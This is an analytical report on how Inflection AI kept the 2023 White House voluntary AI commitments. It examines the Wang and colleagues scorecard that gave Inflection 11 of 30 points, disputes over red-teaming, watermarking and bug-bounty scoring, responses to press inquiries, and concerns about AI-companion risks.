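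No law now in force has clearly ended the commitments under their duration clause. The European Union's AI Act is a stronger candidate than California's SB 53. Its rules for general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025, require developers to document their models and, for the most powerful ones, to test them, secure them and report serious incidents. But the Act applies to models offered in Europe, while the White House described the commitments as a step towards new US laws. Like SB 53, the Act does not cover all eight commitments.

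The Act also sets a different threshold. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, roughly the amount Inflection reported for Inflection-2. Inflection-2 would have been a borderline case under such a rule in 2023, whereas the July clause excluded it because GPT-4 was better.

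## What outside reviewers found

The July scope clause left Inflection with few specific duties, but outside reviewers have mostly judged the company against the full text of the commitments. In the most detailed review, a scorecard, Wang and colleagues gave Inflection 11 points out of 30 (36.7%), the lowest score among the seven original signatories. The average for the seven was 69%.

### How the scorecard works

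Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied every indicator to all sixteen signatories. Each commitment has between two and seven indicators. Public reporting has the most because the White House listed so many things a report should contain. Each indicator is worth one point however hard it is to satisfy, so publishing a list of prohibited uses counts as much as red-teaming a model for every risk the White House named.

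A company earned a point only if the researchers found enough evidence in material the company had published. They ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis, arguing that this was fairer because companies could then control their own scores. They gathered the main documents by hand, used an AI search service to look for more, and stopped at 31 December 2024. No newer scorecard appears to cover Inflection.

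Two authors independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 of them (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Wang and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording and uncertainty about how they applied to each company.

Almost a quarter of the first judgements were in dispute, so a gap of one or two points between companies means little. Inflection trailed the next lowest of the original seven, Amazon and Meta, by much more than that. Amazon and Meta each earned 20 points (66.7%), while Microsoft scored 73.3%, Google 76.7%, Anthropic 80% and OpenAI 83.3%. Inflection tied with four companies that signed in September 2023 (Adobe, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI), and only Apple scored lower, at 13.3%.

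For indicators about a particular model, the researchers assessed each company's flagship at the end of 2024, which for Inflection was Inflection 3.0. They did not check whether the July 2023 commitments covered that model, so a missing point does not necessarily mean that a company broke a commitment.

The scope clause does not explain the low score. Eleven of the 30 indicators come from the three commitments that applied regardless of how powerful a company's models were: information sharing, research on societal risks, and work on society's greatest challenges. Inflection earned three of those eleven points, a smaller share than it earned overall.

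### Where Inflection won and lost points

The full version of the paper by Wang and colleagues gives a reason for each of Inflection's 30 scores.

| Commitment | Points | What earned points | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 0 of 3 (0%) | Nothing | Testing by staff and outside experts, described in too little detail; incomplete coverage of the listed risks |
| Information sharing | 1 of 4 (25%) | Membership of the US AI Safety Institute Consortium | No evidence of private sharing with companies or governments, or of a forum for sensitive information about risks |
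| Model weight security | 0 of 3 (0%) | Nothing | Limits on access to data and code, which did not mention weights; no evidence of an insider-threat programme or of security specific to weights |
| Third-party reporting | 1 of 2 (50%) | Closed pilot of a bug bounty | No earlier bounty to which it could add AI systems |
| Watermarking and provenance | 4 of 4 (100%) | Flagship models that make no audio or images | Not applicable |
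| Public reporting | 3 of 7 (43%) | Capabilities, limitations and prohibited uses | No report on appropriate uses, safety evaluations, societal risks or adversarial testing |
| Research on societal risks | 2 of 4 (50%) | A safety team with real powers; work with the child-safety group Thorn | Membership of a safety working group, without evidence of contributions; no evidence on privacy |
| Society's greatest challenges | 0 of 3 (0%) | Nothing | No evidence of relevant research, training or public education |

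Seven of Inflection's 11 points came from indicators that at least 14 of the 16 companies satisfied. These were the four indicators on watermarking and those on consortium membership, reporting capabilities, and reporting prohibited uses. All 16 companies belonged to the consortium. All 16 also described their models' capabilities, which they had commercial reasons to do anyway.

Four points set Inflection apart from the weakest signatories: the limitations list, the bug bounty, the safety team and child protection. The safety team is the most impressive. Only Google and Inflection earned a point for empowering such a team, and OpenAI, the highest scorer overall, did not. Wang and colleagues credited Inflection because its safety team could block malicious users and make fixes, and because its pre-launch process included safety assessment.

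But the evidence for this point is Inflection's October 2023 policy. Most of the company's staff had left by the scoring date, but the researchers didn't consider the departures because their rules excluded outside sources. The point is a reasonable judgement of the company in 2023, but much less informative about the company that released Inflection 3.0 a year later. The limitations point has a similar problem, since the researchers cite the same policy for it.

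### The four watermarking points

Inflection received a perfect score on watermarking, but Wang and colleagues gave all four points by default to companies whose flagship models made no audio or images. The score therefore does not show that Inflection watermarked anything. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that many companies satisfied these indicators "vacuously".

Inflection's score without the four indicators, 7 out of 26 (27%), gives a better idea of what it did. Anthropic, which benefited from the same rule, falls only from 24 out of 30 (80%) to 20 out of 26 (77%). The default points made up more than a third of Inflection's total and a sixth of Anthropic's, so the rule raised Inflection's score more.

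The default is also debatable. Inflection's language model produced text, but Pi spoke to its users, and the commitment refers to publicly available "systems" as well as models. The White House excluded recognisable AI voices, so Inflection probably still had nothing it needed to watermark. That supports dropping the audio indicator for Inflection, but only weakly supports awarding a point for it.

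The fourth indicator is different because it covers work with others on a technical framework for identifying AI content. A company can do that without making images, and the July text did not limit this duty to models in scope. Inflection had said in October 2023 that it was talking to other companies about standards and supporting industry work to protect children from AI-generated sexual imagery. A generous scorer could have awarded the point on that evidence. Keeping this indicator and dropping the other three would then give Inflection 8 out of 27, or 30%.

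### Could Inflection have earned more for red-teaming?

The zero for red-teaming looks harsh, since Inflection publicly described both internal and external testing. Two of the three missing points are open to dispute.

To earn the point for internal red-teaming, a company had to distinguish its own testing from outsiders' and show that its testing covered misuse, societal risks and national security. Wang and colleagues accepted that Inflection's safety team tested its models, but found no evidence that the tests covered those areas. Their only citation for this is the July 2023 post, in which Inflection AI wrote that the team "continuously pressure tests our models for risks" without naming the risks.

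Inflection's *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* (2023), the October document, was more specific. It listed standards on harmful information and discriminatory conduct, which correspond roughly to misuse and societal risks, and mentioned a biosecurity investigation, which is a matter of national security. But the biosecurity work appears in a passage about recruiting specialists with knowledge that the in-house team lacked, so it is unclear whether Inflection's own staff carried it out. The case for the internal point is therefore arguable but incomplete.

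The case for the external point is somewhat better. Wang and colleagues wrote that Inflection mentioned outside experts but gave no further information about their work, again citing the July post. By October the company had added a little more detail, mentioning its work with mental health professionals and a rule that frontier models had to pass third-party red-teaming before any public launch.

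That still falls short of the published standard, which requires a structured exercise and a description of what the external testers did. Inflection did not say who the professionals were, how many took part, what they tried or what they found. The researchers also denied IBM the point, because it had named an outside testing arrangement without explaining how the tests worked. Cohere and Stability AI earned the point by taking part in a single event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. The only apparent reason to credit one event but not a continuing programme with outside specialists is that outsiders could verify that the event took place.

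Inflection clearly missed the third point, which required testing across all the risk areas in the commitment, including connections to other tools and a model's ability to copy itself. Inflection's policy mentions neither of these, and it describes wider testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as still under way. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point. Google missed it because it left out tool use, and Microsoft because it left out self-replication.

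Wang and colleagues knew about the October policy, because they cite it when they refuse Inflection this third point. They may have judged its evidence on the first two points insufficient, but their stated reasons do not discuss it. Awarding those two points would raise Inflection's score to 13 out of 30, or 43%, still seven points behind Amazon and Meta.

### Disputes over the bug bounty and information sharing

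The scoring could also err in Inflection's favour, as the bug bounty shows. The published criterion requires that the public be able to learn how to take part in a bounty and judge what it does. Inflection's pilot was closed, and the company did not say who had joined, what they had reported or what they had earned. Inflection still received the point, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' treatment of Cohere. Cohere's bounty was also invitation-only, and the researchers refused it the point because they had too little information.

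The other bounty indicator is unfair to Inflection for a different reason. The White House commitment allowed either a new bounty or an expanded one, but Wang and colleagues gave a separate point for each. Inflection lost the second point because it had no earlier programme to expand. A company that fully met the commitment by one route could therefore score only 50%. Google and Meta also lost a point, because they expanded their existing programmes without starting new ones.

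Meta and Microsoft each received two points for information sharing on the scorecard because they belonged to the Frontier Model Forum. One point was for sharing information with other companies, and the other was for using a forum that shares information about risks. The researchers' evidence for the second point was that the forum "shares information as desired", which does not establish that either company had shared anything. Inflection belonged to the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and civil society groups, but Wang and colleagues saw no sign that members exchanged private information there.

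This guarantees some of the scoring advantage that the paper finds for forum members. It explains only a small part of the gap between Inflection and those members, since two more points would still have left Inflection far below every one of them.

### What a zero can show

Wang and colleagues gave a zero whether they found nothing relevant or something insufficient. They say that a company may have kept a commitment without publishing proof, since only the commitment on public reporting required disclosure.

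A zero reveals less when a company had a reason to stay silent. This is clearest for model weight security, because describing defences in detail may help an attacker. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on it, including Meta. Inflection had said that it was withholding some of its security measures for this reason, so its score could have gone to a company with excellent protection or none.

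Inflection's zero for helping to address society's greatest challenges is stronger evidence of inactivity, because companies usually publicise their work on cancer, climate change or education. Wang and colleagues consider the reasons for secrecy here "less well grounded". In Inflection's defence, none of the sixteen companies earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, and Inflection was far smaller than Google or Microsoft. But a company does not need a frontier model or a large laboratory to support an educational programme, and the researchers found no sign that Inflection had supported one.

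The researchers found no published safety evaluations, discussion of societal risks or results of adversarial testing from Inflection. An internal report would not have met the public reporting commitment, because the promise was to inform the public. The July commitments probably did not require such a report for Inflection's models. However, in October 2023 Inflection wrote that it was setting up a process to release "applicable safety documentation" with each new model. Given that statement, the missing reports count against the company even if the July commitments never covered its models.

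Depending on its contents, the technical safety paper that Inflection had twice announced might have earned the company the three points it missed for safety evaluations, societal risks and adversarial testing, and one for advancing safety research. It might also have supplied the details that Inflection lost its red-teaming points for omitting.

Wang and colleagues list Inflection among eight signatories that had discussed their conduct in relation to the commitments. They cite Inflection's July post, which was published on the day the company signed and so could not cover what it did afterwards. They recommend that companies publish a progress report within about six months of making such commitments, and they praise an Anthropic page that matches each of its commitments to the actions it has taken. Inflection's October policy came closest to this, but it did not match its contents to the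 White House list.

### Reviews based on questions to the companies

For her July 2024 *MIT Technology Review* article "AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?", Melissa Heikkilä asked the seven original signatories what they had done about each commitment. Six replied and Inflection did not, according to Wang and colleagues. The article, which included comments from outside researchers, found progress on technical measures such as red-teaming and watermarking, and investment in safety research, but less evidence of information sharing, third-party reporting and public reporting.

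Inflection could have used the survey to describe unpublished work, such as private information sharing or the security of its weights. It did not answer, so those questions remained open. Its silence is poor evidence that it had done nothing, because most of its staff had left four months earlier and the people who received the questions may not have known the answers.

Even large companies can struggle with such requests. In December 2024 the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, asked Amazon's press office for a statement on its voluntary AI commitments. An Amazon communications manager apologised that staff absences had delayed the answer, according to correspondence published by the Brennan Center (2025). But Amazon promised a reply, and it had also answered Heikkilä. Inflection did not reply to her, which counts slightly against the openness it had promised in July 2023 under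 the heading "Go public, be honest".

Other reviewers at the time were unimpressed with the signatories as a group. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* described adherence after one year as "patchy". The University of Michigan School of Information quoted its lecturer Merve Hickok, who saw "some good practices" in how companies treated their own products but thought the companies were nowhere near good governance or the protection of rights. These reviews help put Inflection's low score in context, but they don't provide the missing evidence about its conduct.

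### The risks of an AI companion

A different criticism of Inflection came from an online forum discussion of the policies companies had written for the British AI safety summit. The main review there left Inflection out because it was a late addition to the list. One commenter then read Inflection's policy and approved of what the company had written about red-teaming and security, but worried about its basic plan to build an AI that would be a person's adviser, teacher and companion, perhaps for decades. The commenter thought Inflection had not grappled with the risks particular to that plan.

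The criticism is largely fair. The policy had promised research into the opportunities and risks of AI companionship, and the work with mental health professionals was clearly relevant to Pi. But the policy did not name any risks of a long relationship with an AI, such as a user becoming dependent on it or a company exploiting the user's trust. It also did not explain what Inflection would do if its research found that companionship was harming people.

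The White House text has the same weakness, since its list of risks for red-teaming includes nothing specific about emotional dependence. Wang and colleagues took their indicators from that text, so they had no separate indicator for it either. Inflection could have earned all 30 points without showing that confiding in Pi for years was good for users.
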